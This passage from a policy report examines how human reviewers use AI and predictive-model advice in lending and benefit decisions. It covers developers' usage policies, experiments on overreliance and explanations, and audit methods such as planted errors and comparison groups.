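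Full automation with appeal is the cheapest arrangement, and British law already allows lenders to use it with safeguards. Human reviewers can focus on people who object and who may bring new evidence. Posner and Saran imagine a similar system for low-stakes disputes that turn on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. The weakness of relying on appeals is that many people won't file one. Suppose a model wrongly denies 1,000 applicants, 10% of them appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed. The institution corrects 60 errors and leaves 940. If reviewers instead checked denials beforehand and caught only a fifth of the errors, they would correct 200. Appeals would correct more than that if most people appealed, which is more likely when notices identify the facts the institution used and an appeal takes a few minutes.

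For most lending, the strongest case is for having a model extract the information and a scorecard score it, because this makes the reasons exact and the remaining errors easy to check. A person who reads the evidence has to make the benefit decisions that depend on judgment, and a model can help them find that evidence.

### What AI developers allow

A developer's terms may rule out some of these arrangements even where the law permits them. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit and essential government services. A British lender that used an OpenAI model to refuse loans without human review could comply with the 2025 act and still breach its contract.

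Anthropic's policy, effective September 2025, classifies loan approvals and creditworthiness judgments as high-risk uses. When the output reaches consumers, a qualified professional must review it before it becomes final, and the business must disclose that it used AI. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits making automated decisions without human supervision if they materially harm people's rights in areas such as finance and social welfare. Because this rule covers only harmful decisions, it appears to allow automatic approvals as long as humans make the denials.

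Meta's policy for its open Llama models prohibits unlawful discrimination in credit but has no comparable rule on human review. A lender that runs such a model on its own servers is limited mainly by the law. Developers revise their terms often, so each institution has to check the version that applies to its contract.

None of these policies specifies how much of the file a reviewer must read. A lender could satisfy the wording with the nominal approval that Green criticizes, and a developer would have trouble detecting it. The policies are also unclear about using models for extraction. If a language model misreads an applicant's income and a scorecard refuses her as a result, the scorecard has made the final calculation, but the developer could reasonably say that its model helped automate a high-stakes decision. A lender that wants to use this arrangement without a reviewer should settle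 that point with the developer in writing.

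## How model advice changes reviewers' decisions

When a model advises and a person decides, applicants are protected only if the reviewer accepts good recommendations and catches bad ones. Researchers can test this by giving some professionals a mix of right and wrong advice and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who get none. In two of the three main experiments in benefits and lending, the researchers fixed each recommendation in advance, and in the third the advice came from predictive models. None of the three therefore shows how people respond to a language model's live recommendations.

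### Food assistance questions with a simulated chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from California nonprofits between May and July 2025. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, the state's version of SNAP. The questions covered mistakes that often turn up in federal quality reviews, and at least two experts confirmed each correct answer. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. Clients who are over 60 or disabled can deduct it, but most others cannot.

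A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, had written the suggestions beforehand. For each question, the researchers picked the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one, if the models had produced any. They could then mix the two kinds to simulate a chatbot with any accuracy from 53% to 100%.

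| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Even the worst suggestions raised the average score. The median time per question was about 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without.

Wrong suggestions did more harm than the averages show. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, some saw a right one and the control group saw none. Caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly on their own, 73% with right advice and 18.5% with wrong advice. On four questions, caseworkers had to apply a rule to a client's circumstances, as with the medical travel, which benefits reviewers also do routinely. The control group scored 33% on these four, and people who saw a wrong suggestion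 scored 7%.

These caseworkers advise clients and do not decide claims. Agency staff who decide eligibility have more training in SNAP and deal with fewer programs, so their unaided answers would probably be better. They could also look up the rules, whereas Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools. The suggestions did not quote any policy either. 37% of the participants failed a difficult check of whether they were reading carefully, but excluding them gave similar results, and busy agency staff may be no more attentive.

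### How accurate advice has to be

The results for the 35 questions can be used to work out how often advice must be right for people to do better with it than without it. If the share of right suggestions is a, caseworkers break even when:

0.729a + 0.185(1 − a) = 0.38

The left side is their expected score with advice, and the right side is their score alone. Solving for a gives (0.38 − 0.185) ÷ (0.729 − 0.185), or about 0.36. On these questions, advice helps on average if it is right more than about 36% of the time.

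That standard is easy to meet because most of the 35 questions were hard. The same calculation gives very different results when the questions are grouped by difficulty.

| Questions | Score alone | With right advice | With wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

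On an easy question, right advice raises accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, because most people already know the answer. Wrong advice lowers it by 45 points, because people abandon answers they would have gotten right, so it takes more than four right suggestions to make up for one wrong one. On a hard question, right advice raises accuracy by 45 points and wrong advice lowers it by only 9, since few people knew the answer to begin with.

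A chatbot that is right 80% of the time at every level of difficulty would raise the expected number of correct answers on 100 hard questions from 22 to 57. On 100 easy questions, it would lower the number from 75 to 74.

The break-even accuracy for easy questions is the least certain. The estimate uses four questions that Gosciak and colleagues classed as easy because the control group did well on them. Some of that success was probably luck, which would make the estimate too high. Three questions that the researchers chose in advance for everyone to answer avoid this problem, and they give a break-even accuracy of about 59%. For the whole test, a line fitted to the caseworkers' total scores gives a break-even accuracy of about 48%.

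The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't change how people respond to right or wrong advice. That seems to have been roughly true during this short test, but it might not hold over months of use. The researchers chose the most plausible errors they could find, so more obvious errors might do less damage.

An agency therefore needs to know how accurate its model is on the cases that its staff find easy, because a single overall figure can be misleading. A chatbot that the company Nava built for Los Angeles caseworkers answered 85% of the test's questions correctly, and 76% when the researchers removed the answer options. The first figure is above the threshold for easy questions and the second is below it, but neither measures accuracy on easy questions alone. If the chatbot rarely failed on easy questions, it could still help with all of them, even with an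 overall accuracy below the threshold.

The missing rent in the earlier loan example is an easy case of this kind. An officer who accepts the model's income figure makes a mistake she would probably not have made without the model.

Break-even accuracy is also only a minimum, because it weights all errors equally and compares advice with no help at all. An agency might do better by spending the money on training or a searchable policy manual.

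### Good advice that people ignored

When the chatbot's suggestions were good, caseworkers lost more accuracy by not following correct suggestions (underreliance) than by following incorrect ones (overreliance). Those who saw the most accurate suggestions scored 76%, but would have scored about 98% if they had followed every one. Even when all the suggestions were correct, caseworkers got 35% of the hard questions wrong. Scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy until that accuracy reached about 80%, then began to level off. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider underreliance a much bigger problem than overreliance if chatbots keep improving.

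They attribute the plateau to a lack of trust and difficulty judging quality. After the test, the caseworkers estimated what share of the suggestions had been correct. The correlation between their estimates and the true share was only 0.04. More than half of the caseworkers had seen suggestions that were at least 96% accurate, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. Even so, those who had seen many wrong suggestions mostly did not realize it.

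Consistent with this result, how often people agreed with the chatbot did not change significantly with its accuracy or over the course of the test. Past agreement was a better predictor, since people who had agreed more often up to a given question were more likely to agree with the next suggestion. Each person seems to have settled on a level of trust and kept to it.

Caseworkers scored about 0.27 points higher for each extra point of accuracy they attributed to the chatbot. This is probably because even the worst simulated chatbot was about as accurate as caseworkers working alone, so following it more often usually helped. Years of experience made little difference.

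An agency therefore can't treat staff's stated trust in a model as useful evidence of the model's quality. If a vendor's update made many more errors, reviewers might keep agreeing with the model at the same rate. The agency would have to check a sample of cases itself to detect the problem.

Telling reviewers to trust an accurate model more would raise their scores, but it would also weaken the reason for having them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well without meeting that definition. In the caseworker experiment, a person who accepted every suggestion from a 96% accurate chatbot would have outscored the average careful reader by about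 20 points while catching none of the chatbot's errors.

### Fair and biased advice for bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The advice came from random forests, a type of tree ensemble, so the experiment provides evidence about predictive models.

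The applicants were 528 real people who had done simple tasks. In the lending task, each received credits worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The bankers then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to lend to. Their pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned. The recruiters did the same for a "job" adding numbers.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, and it strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers also warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

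The Commission has described the results in two ways that seem to conflict but are both accurate. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice." The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow advice from either kind of system. The first statement is about how often people followed the advice. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The second statement compares the two models, and people chose the applicant with the clearly better grade no more often with the fair model than with the biased one.

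The model's advice changed whom the professionals chose. Without a model, they tended to favor women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the biased one. The biased model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not remove the bias over nationality.

A small influence can reverse reviewers' overall preference if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose reviewers who work alone choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs that each contain a man and a woman. A biased model then persuades them to switch to the man in 40 pairs. Only 4% of their choices have changed, but they now choose the woman in 480 pairs and the man in 520. Someone who looked only at how often reviewers overrode the model would think it had little influence.

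The professionals in this experiment constantly departed from the model's advice, but its preference for men still showed up in the results. Frequent overrides therefore may not show real oversight. A lender in Europe might cite them as evidence that it does not "draw strongly" on a model's output, the test from the *SCHUFA* ruling. To detect this kind of bias, the lender has to compare final decisions made with and without the advice.

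Before the test in Gaudeul and colleagues' study, each professional stated which types of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in all three groups, whether or not they had a model, so the model neither removed their biases nor increased their effect. These results don't fully support the study's stronger conclusion that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the biased one more often when it agreed with them.

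Most participants would have earned significantly more money by following the model's advice, but the groups with a model earned no more than the group without one. In interviews and workshops afterward, some participants doubted that software could judge an applicant's interview. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the model's had been right, and they asked for guidance on when to override the model. They put their employer's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted.

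The setting was far from real lending, since only a few euros were at stake and a banker had to pick one of two applicants and could not refuse both. People may pay more attention to advice when a bad loan could damage their careers, or less when they have a full credit file to read. The finding most likely to apply to real lending is that a plain warning about bias did not make people follow the biased model any less than the fair one.

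### Egyptian loan officers and a chatbot

Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, tested the effect of advice on 720 loan officers at 29 microfinance lenders in Egypt between November 2024 and May 2025. The officers judged real applications from a set of 50 past loans to small businesses, of which 60% had been repaid and 40% had defaulted. Jung randomly gave each application a man's or a woman's name and paid the officers according to how the loans had turned out.

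In the first round, when officers had no AI advice, they approved the same application 4.4 percentage points more often under a man's name. Nearly all of the gap came from greater leniency toward men's weak applications. The gap was 9.6 points among loans that later defaulted and too small to be significant among loans that were repaid. Doubling the pay for accurate decisions closed the gap, which fits the Financial Stability Board's view that reviewers need both the authority and an incentive to intervene.

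In the second round, each officer judged ten new applications. One group had no advice. A second group saw a recommendation from a chatbot built on GPT-4o, with two reasons for it. A third group saw the same advice and could also ask the chatbot questions. Jung calls the second and third groups the "non-generative" and "generative" AI groups, but GPT-4o wrote the reasons for both, so comparing them tests the effect of conversation.

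Jung set the recommendations in advance so that eight of every ten were right. The chatbot recommended approving all six loans that had been repaid and rejecting two of the four that had defaulted, but it wrongly recommended approving the other two. This advice was much more accurate than GPT-4o's own predictions, which were right for 48% of the 50 loans when Jung tested it.

| Approach | Correct decisions |
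|---|---|
| Officers without advice | About 55% |
| Officers who could question the chatbot | 61.9% |
| Officers who only saw its advice | 64.2% |
| Following every recommendation | 80% |

Overall, advice improved the loan officers' accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, about a third of what they would have gained by following every recommendation. The caseworkers who saw the best suggestions achieved a little more than half of their possible gain. Approving every loan application would have been right 60% of the time, because 60% of the loans had been repaid. Advice raised the officers' accuracy from below 60% to slightly above it. Approving everyone would still be a poor policy, since a default usually costs a lender more than a good loan earns.

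Officers who could question the chatbot spent 45% more time on their reviews but did not make better decisions. Jung had told them to ask about at least three of the ten applications, but they asked about 2.3 on average and rarely followed up. Conversation might help people who ask more questions.

Being able to question the chatbot seems to have brought back loan officers' leniency toward men. When the chatbot wrongly recommended approving a weak loan, officers who could question it followed the advice 11.3 percentage points more often for men's names, compared with officers who only saw the recommendation. This difference did not appear when the chatbot was right. Officers also asked more questions about wrong recommendations to approve, and disagreed with them more, when the application had a woman's name than when it had a man's.

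In this case, the extra suspicion toward women led to better decisions because the loans had defaulted. The problem is that men's applications did not get the same scrutiny.

A counterfactual test of the chatbot's recommendations would not have detected this gender bias. Jung had kept the recommendation the same for both names, so the bias came from how officers used the advice. A lender that tests only its model can pass the test and still make biased decisions. It also has to run the comparison on the decisions its officers sign, for instance by giving different officers copies of a file with different names.

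The result should be replicated before anyone relies on its exact size. The wrong approvals involved only about ten loan files, two in each of five sets. When Jung identified weak loans with a machine learning model instead of by their actual outcomes, the estimate ranged from 10.1 points under a strict definition of weakness to a statistically insignificant 5.9 under a looser one. The pattern was stronger among officers with a college education and those who had used AI before, but these subgroup comparisons are less reliable than the main result.

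The experiment also included no cases in which the chatbot recommended rejecting a loan that would have been repaid, the mistake that matters most to a creditworthy applicant. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an officer would overrule such a recommendation, which is the main protection that human review is supposed to offer.

### Measuring the errors that advice causes

People who answer incorrectly after receiving wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, so their error rate alone can overstate overreliance. In the caseworker experiment, people who saw a wrong suggestion answered 81.5% of the questions incorrectly, while a control group that saw no suggestion got 62% of the same questions wrong. The wrong suggestions therefore raised the error rate by 19.5 percentage points overall, and by 45 points on easy questions.

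*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses a stricter count of overreliance for this reason. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. In the July study, people checked legal requirements with and without an AI tool called the Default Assistant. The study counted overreliance only when assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation about a requirement that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. Similarly, it measured the benefit by counting the requirements that people got right with good advice and wrong without it.

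By these measures, assisted reviewers generally did better than both unassisted reviewers and the tool alone. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, and the gains from its good advice outweighed the losses from the wrong recommendations they accepted.

A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Gosciak and colleagues, found that people and AI together tend to perform worse than whichever of the two is better alone. The Egyptian officers did worse than the chatbot that advised them, and so did the caseworkers who received mostly correct suggestions. A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes and the person recognizes which of them is right.

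The type of task may explain the better result. A person who checks one requirement at a time can often find a document that shows whether it is met, such as proof that the defendant received the lawsuit, while a loan officer who is told to approve a business loan has nothing in the file that proves whether the borrower will repay. If this explanation is right, it is another reason to have reviewers check extracted facts, such as an applicant's income, instead of recommendations.

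## What explanations and other review designs do to error detection

Written reasons can give a loan officer something to check, such as the income figure in the missing-rent case, but they can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. For a choice between two options, such as approving and denying, the overall effect is:

change in accuracy = a × (change in following right recommendations) − (1 − a) × (change in following wrong ones)

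Here a is the share of recommendations that are right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and showing its reasons makes reviewers 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation. Accuracy rises by 6 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), but reviewers catch fewer of the model's errors. Showing reasons can therefore improve an institution's average results while weakening the protection that review is supposed to give applicants.

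### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied real applications to MIT Solve, a program that funds social ventures. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 health proposals should advance to the next round. They made some decisions without AI and others with a recommendation from GPT-4, a 2023 model, shown either alone or with GPT-4's own explanation.

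The findings of one study on AI advice have changed between versions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that evaluators with AI advice rejected proposals 9 percentage points more often than those without it. Adding reasons made evaluators follow the advice 12 points more often on subjective criteria but made no difference on objective ones. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presented the extra rejections as a sign of rigor. The 2025 version of the study also measured the quality of the decisions. Evaluators with AI advice made better decisions than those without it, whether or not the advice came with reasons. Reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions further.

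The newest version, which Wright (2026) described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, is less favorable to explanations. Only recommendations without explanations improved decisions. Evaluators who also saw explanations were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and they rejected more proposals that should have advanced.

According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the right answers came from a panel of four human experts, so a better decision here means one closer to the panel's opinion. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. Even if bare recommendations improved on no AI and recommendations with reasons did not, the difference between the two kinds of recommendation could be small. The rise in wrongly rejected proposals is more direct evidence of harm.

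Evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI groups, compared with 54% when they could not see its recommendations, so the advice changed at least 21 of every 100 decisions. Because the agreement rate was similar in both AI groups, the extra mistakes show up only in separate counts of rejections and approvals.

Judging a proposal is like judging a small business loan application, because nothing in the file proves which decision is right, and the institution never sees what a wrongly rejected proposal or loan would have achieved. Proposals are less like food assistance claims, where pay stubs and written rules usually determine the amount.

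### Reasons for guesses about income

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people online. Half used census data to guess whether a person earned more than a set amount, and half used personal details to guess whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw reasons written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

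Giving reasons did not significantly change accuracy, whatever their style. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none, and extremely persuasive reasons did not increase this further. In a follow-up analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time in these tasks. By the formula above, following every prediction 5 percentage points more often would have raised accuracy by 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a small one.

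The task also gave participants no way to check reasons against documents, which is the main way reasons might help. A loan officer has bank statements, but a participant who read that someone's education suggested a high income had no document to check. However, participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, and loan officers rarely get such quick feedback.

In another 2026 experiment, by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of a model's errors when it gave fluent reasons and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In an August revision, however, the researchers reported that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = .055), and they concluded that no single kind works everywhere. DHInsights' *When AI explains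 itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a similarly qualified result from medicine, where explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

### Text that reassures

An explanation may raise confidence simply because it is there. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the model's attributions into well-written explanations, then also acted as the readers. Because no people took part, the results are only weak evidence about human reviewers.

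The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on four of the five tasks. Readers rated their confidence at 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching explanation and 3.90 with one written for a different week. The increase from 3.81 to 3.90 was just short of statistical significance.

In the remaining task, the researchers distorted the input data to make the forecasts unreliable. Readers flagged 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the distorted data. Similarly, a faithful explanation of a credit score based on the wrong income could make that income look normal.

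### Reasons that reveal unfairness

The best argument for explanations is that they can expose faults that a recommendation alone would hide. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalized non-white or female borrowers, participants overrode it more often, even though following it would have earned more money.

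When their bonuses depended on repayment, though, participants asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They were less likely to avoid explanations that seemed purely financial or left out demographics. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. So if a lender puts reasons behind an optional button, the number of clicks will be a poor measure of how useful the reasons are, and officers whose pay depends on repayment may have a motive not to look.

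### Evidence without a verdict

A system can also help a reviewer find evidence without telling her what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with an assistant that checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of human raters saw different parts of this output.

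The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts were right for only 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

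Evidence alone was the only display that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but did enough harm when it was wrong to cancel the gain.

For the applicant whose rental income was missing, an evidence-only system would show the loan officer the lease, the deposits and the lender's rule on rental income, and leave her to calculate the total. This would fail if the model had overlooked the lease, because the selected passages would not include it. The raters could search the web, and an officer likewise needs the whole file and enough time to look beyond the selected passages.

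The benefit also disappeared as the raters gained practice. Across the full set of 1,918 sentences, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were unaided. Experienced loan officers may resemble these practiced raters more than beginners do, so a display that helps new staff may not help them.

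Jain and colleagues got their best overall result by accepting the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high and using human ratings for the rest. This method was right 91.3% of the time when raters had evidence on screen, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But several people rated each difficult sentence and the majority decided, whereas one officer usually handles a loan. The method also goes beyond advisory use because it automates the cases where the assistant's confidence is high.

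### Arguments for and against each option

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a display that argues for and against several options. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law that each post broke. A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested law with a reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against the possible laws, with none selected in advance. The AI gave everyone in the last two groups correct advice on one illegal post and a planted error on another.

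| AI advice | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 46% correct | 74% correct |
| Right | 86.7% correct | 82% correct |

The gain on wrong advice was large, at 28 points, and was greatest when the wrong law was plausible. The second display misled fewer people than a single highlighted answer even though it was slanted toward the wrong law. The researchers gave that law stronger supporting arguments and often gave its rivals little or no real content.

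The 4.7-point loss on correct advice was not statistically significant, but the study could not rule out a real loss. If both differences are accurate, people get more cases right overall with arguments for and against only when the advice is wrong more than about 14% of the time (4.7 ÷ 32.7). With advice that is right 95% of the time, they would get about 85% of cases right with a single suggestion and 82% with the arguments. An agency might still prefer the arguments if it considers wrongful denials much worse than other errors.

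People also took longer with the arguments, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the advice was right. The reasons they wrote were no better than those written by people who had a single suggestion or no AI. This matters for a benefits referee, who has to reach the right result and write a ruling that supports it.

Matching a post to a law is fairly similar to matching a claimant's circumstances to a benefit rule. For the warehouse worker who quit, such a display could show his two requests to return to the day shift next to the employer's statement that he resigned. But the participants were ordinary internet users working with unfamiliar criminal law. A referee who knows the rule on good cause may gain less from the arguments and may also be harder to mislead with a single suggestion.

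### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another design withholds the model's advice until the reviewer has reached her own view. In the document-review tool described in *DOCUEVAL* (2025), the reviewer completes an evaluation, and the software then shows the model's version beside hers and highlights the differences. For each criterion, she can see the model's justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clause.

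Jain and colleagues cite 2021 research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which found that requiring people to make an initial decision can reduce overreliance. Sekwenz and colleagues caution that designs that make people deliberate often take more effort and are less pleasant to use. A reviewer who reads the whole file first also saves little time, and saving time may be why the institution bought the model. The institution could limit the procedure to borderline files or a random sample.

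In lending, having the loan officer record her decision and reasons before she sees the model's recommendation has a legal advantage. If she denies the application, the lender has good evidence that the model did not cause the denial, and it can base the adverse action notice on her reasons. This works only if she reads the original documents and not a model's summary.

The lender can also use the record to see whether the recommendation changed an officer's decision. If an officer first approves an application and then denies it after seeing the recommendation, the lender can ask her which fact changed her mind. If she cannot name one, a second officer can review the file. However, officers may take less care over a first answer that they expect to revise, so these answers are an imperfect measure of how they would decide without the model.

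### Simplified signals

Hoong and Dreyfuss tested simplified signals, which reduce a detailed score to a few labels, with 150 loan specialists. A lender might replace default probabilities such as 19% and 21% with "low," "uncertain" and "high." Officers could then follow the model where it is reliable and concentrate on the uncertain group, without giving too much weight to a two-point difference.

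Grouping probabilities into categories discards information. If "high" covers every probability above 30%, an officer cannot tell an applicant at 31% from one at 80%. The lender therefore has to decide where to put the boundaries, based on past results and on what its officers can learn from the file that the model does not use.

This design suits a predictive model with calibrated scores better than a language model, because a label based on the probability that a language model assigns to the word "deny" would not measure the risk of default. Like a score, a label such as "high risk" is not a specific reason for a refusal.

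### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Institutions can easily count how often reviewers disagree with a model. In an invented example, two benefit offices each process 1,000 files and override 20 of the model's recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 18 | 15 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 2 | 5 |
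| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 140 |

Both offices have an override rate of 2%. Caseworkers in Office A catch 90% of the model's errors, while those in Office B catch 10%. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two offices apart. The caseworkers may not notice the problem either, as in the food assistance experiment.

To tell the offices apart, someone has to check whether each override was right, and also check files in which the caseworker agreed with the model. If experienced staff re-examined 100 of those agreed files, chosen at random from each office, they should find about 14 errors in Office B and probably none in Office A. They should work from the original documents without seeing the model's recommendation, because seeing it may lead them to make the same mistake as the caseworker.

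A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but it can still check whether the income figure was right, whether the officer applied the lender's policy and whether the stated reasons match the file. These checks can't show that every refusal was a good prediction, but they would reveal the missing rent.

### Planted errors

Real errors may be too rare for an institution to measure how many its reviewers catch. If a model is right 98% of the time, a reviewer sees an average of one wrong recommendation in 50 files. According to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organizations may also find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check AI as it becomes more reliable.

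An institution can address both problems by planting errors. It takes closed files with known answers, attaches a wrong recommendation to some, and mixes the files into the reviewers' normal work. A lender could remove the rent from an income calculation but leave the lease in the file. A supervisor has to stop each planted file before it produces a real letter or payment.

The test needs enough files to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. If they catch 3 of 10, it could be from about 7% to 65%. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones, because reviewers may spot an absurd income figure but miss a plausible one.

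The institution should include correct recommendations in the test and count how many of them reviewers override. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by overriding everything. It should also test wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately, since the MIT Solve evaluators were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject. By showing reasons to some reviewers and not to others, the institution can learn whether its own explanations help people catch errors.

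### Time and a comparison without advice

Time per case can reveal reviews that are too short to be real. An officer who approves a recommendation on a 60-page file in 40 seconds has not read it. But more time doesn't guarantee better review. Egyptian loan officers who could question a chatbot spent more time but did not review better.

Timing also has to cover the whole review. Marusich and colleagues started timing only after the full explanation had appeared on the screen, so their measurements leave out much of the reading. A lender that measured time this way would underestimate how much time explanations add.

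A lender should use logs of the documents that officers open to find files that nobody examined, but be more cautious about concluding that more clicks cause better decisions. In the 2024 draft of the MIT Solve study, evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria were more likely to override it. Checking may have led them to disagree, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

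None of these measures shows whether reviewers decide better with the model than without it. To find out, the institution has to assign some files at random to reviewers who see no advice, then have experienced staff check both sets of decisions. Lane and colleagues included a group without advice, so they could tell that recommendations alone improved decisions. Marusich and colleagues had no such group, so their experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o's predictions helped people.

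The comparison group also has to be large enough. If about 30% of applications are denied and each group has 1,000 files, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 4 percentage points between the groups' denial rates. To detect a smaller effect, a lender can give copies of the same closed files to different officers, some with the advice and some without, so that differences between applicants don't affect the comparison.

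## Results from lenders and benefit agencies

Few institutions have published comparisons of how well their reviewers decide with and without a model's advice. Most measured results from real use come from lenders that use predictive models. Agencies that have adopted language models have mostly published estimates of time saved.

### A Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers

At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers decided on loans alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and an officer has made the decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this last arrangement in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The AI is a predictive model that uses tree ensembles and more than 20,000 variables.

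The company gave up full automation partly because regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer set higher rates to offset high risk. The company also wanted to reach a wider range of business owners, some of whom were harder to judge from data alone.

For each application, the AI recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then makes the decision and records the reasons.

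These officers often overrode the AI. The study covers 18,490 loans that they approved in 2024, and the AI had recommended denying 61% of them. The officers also set more generous terms than the AI proposed.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |

### Estimating what the officers added

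Chen and colleagues measure an officer's contribution to each loan as a percentage of the amount lent:

contribution = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

The lender's records show the actual profit. To estimate the profit with smaller credit lines, the researchers assume that borrowers would have borrowed proportionally less and been just as likely to default.

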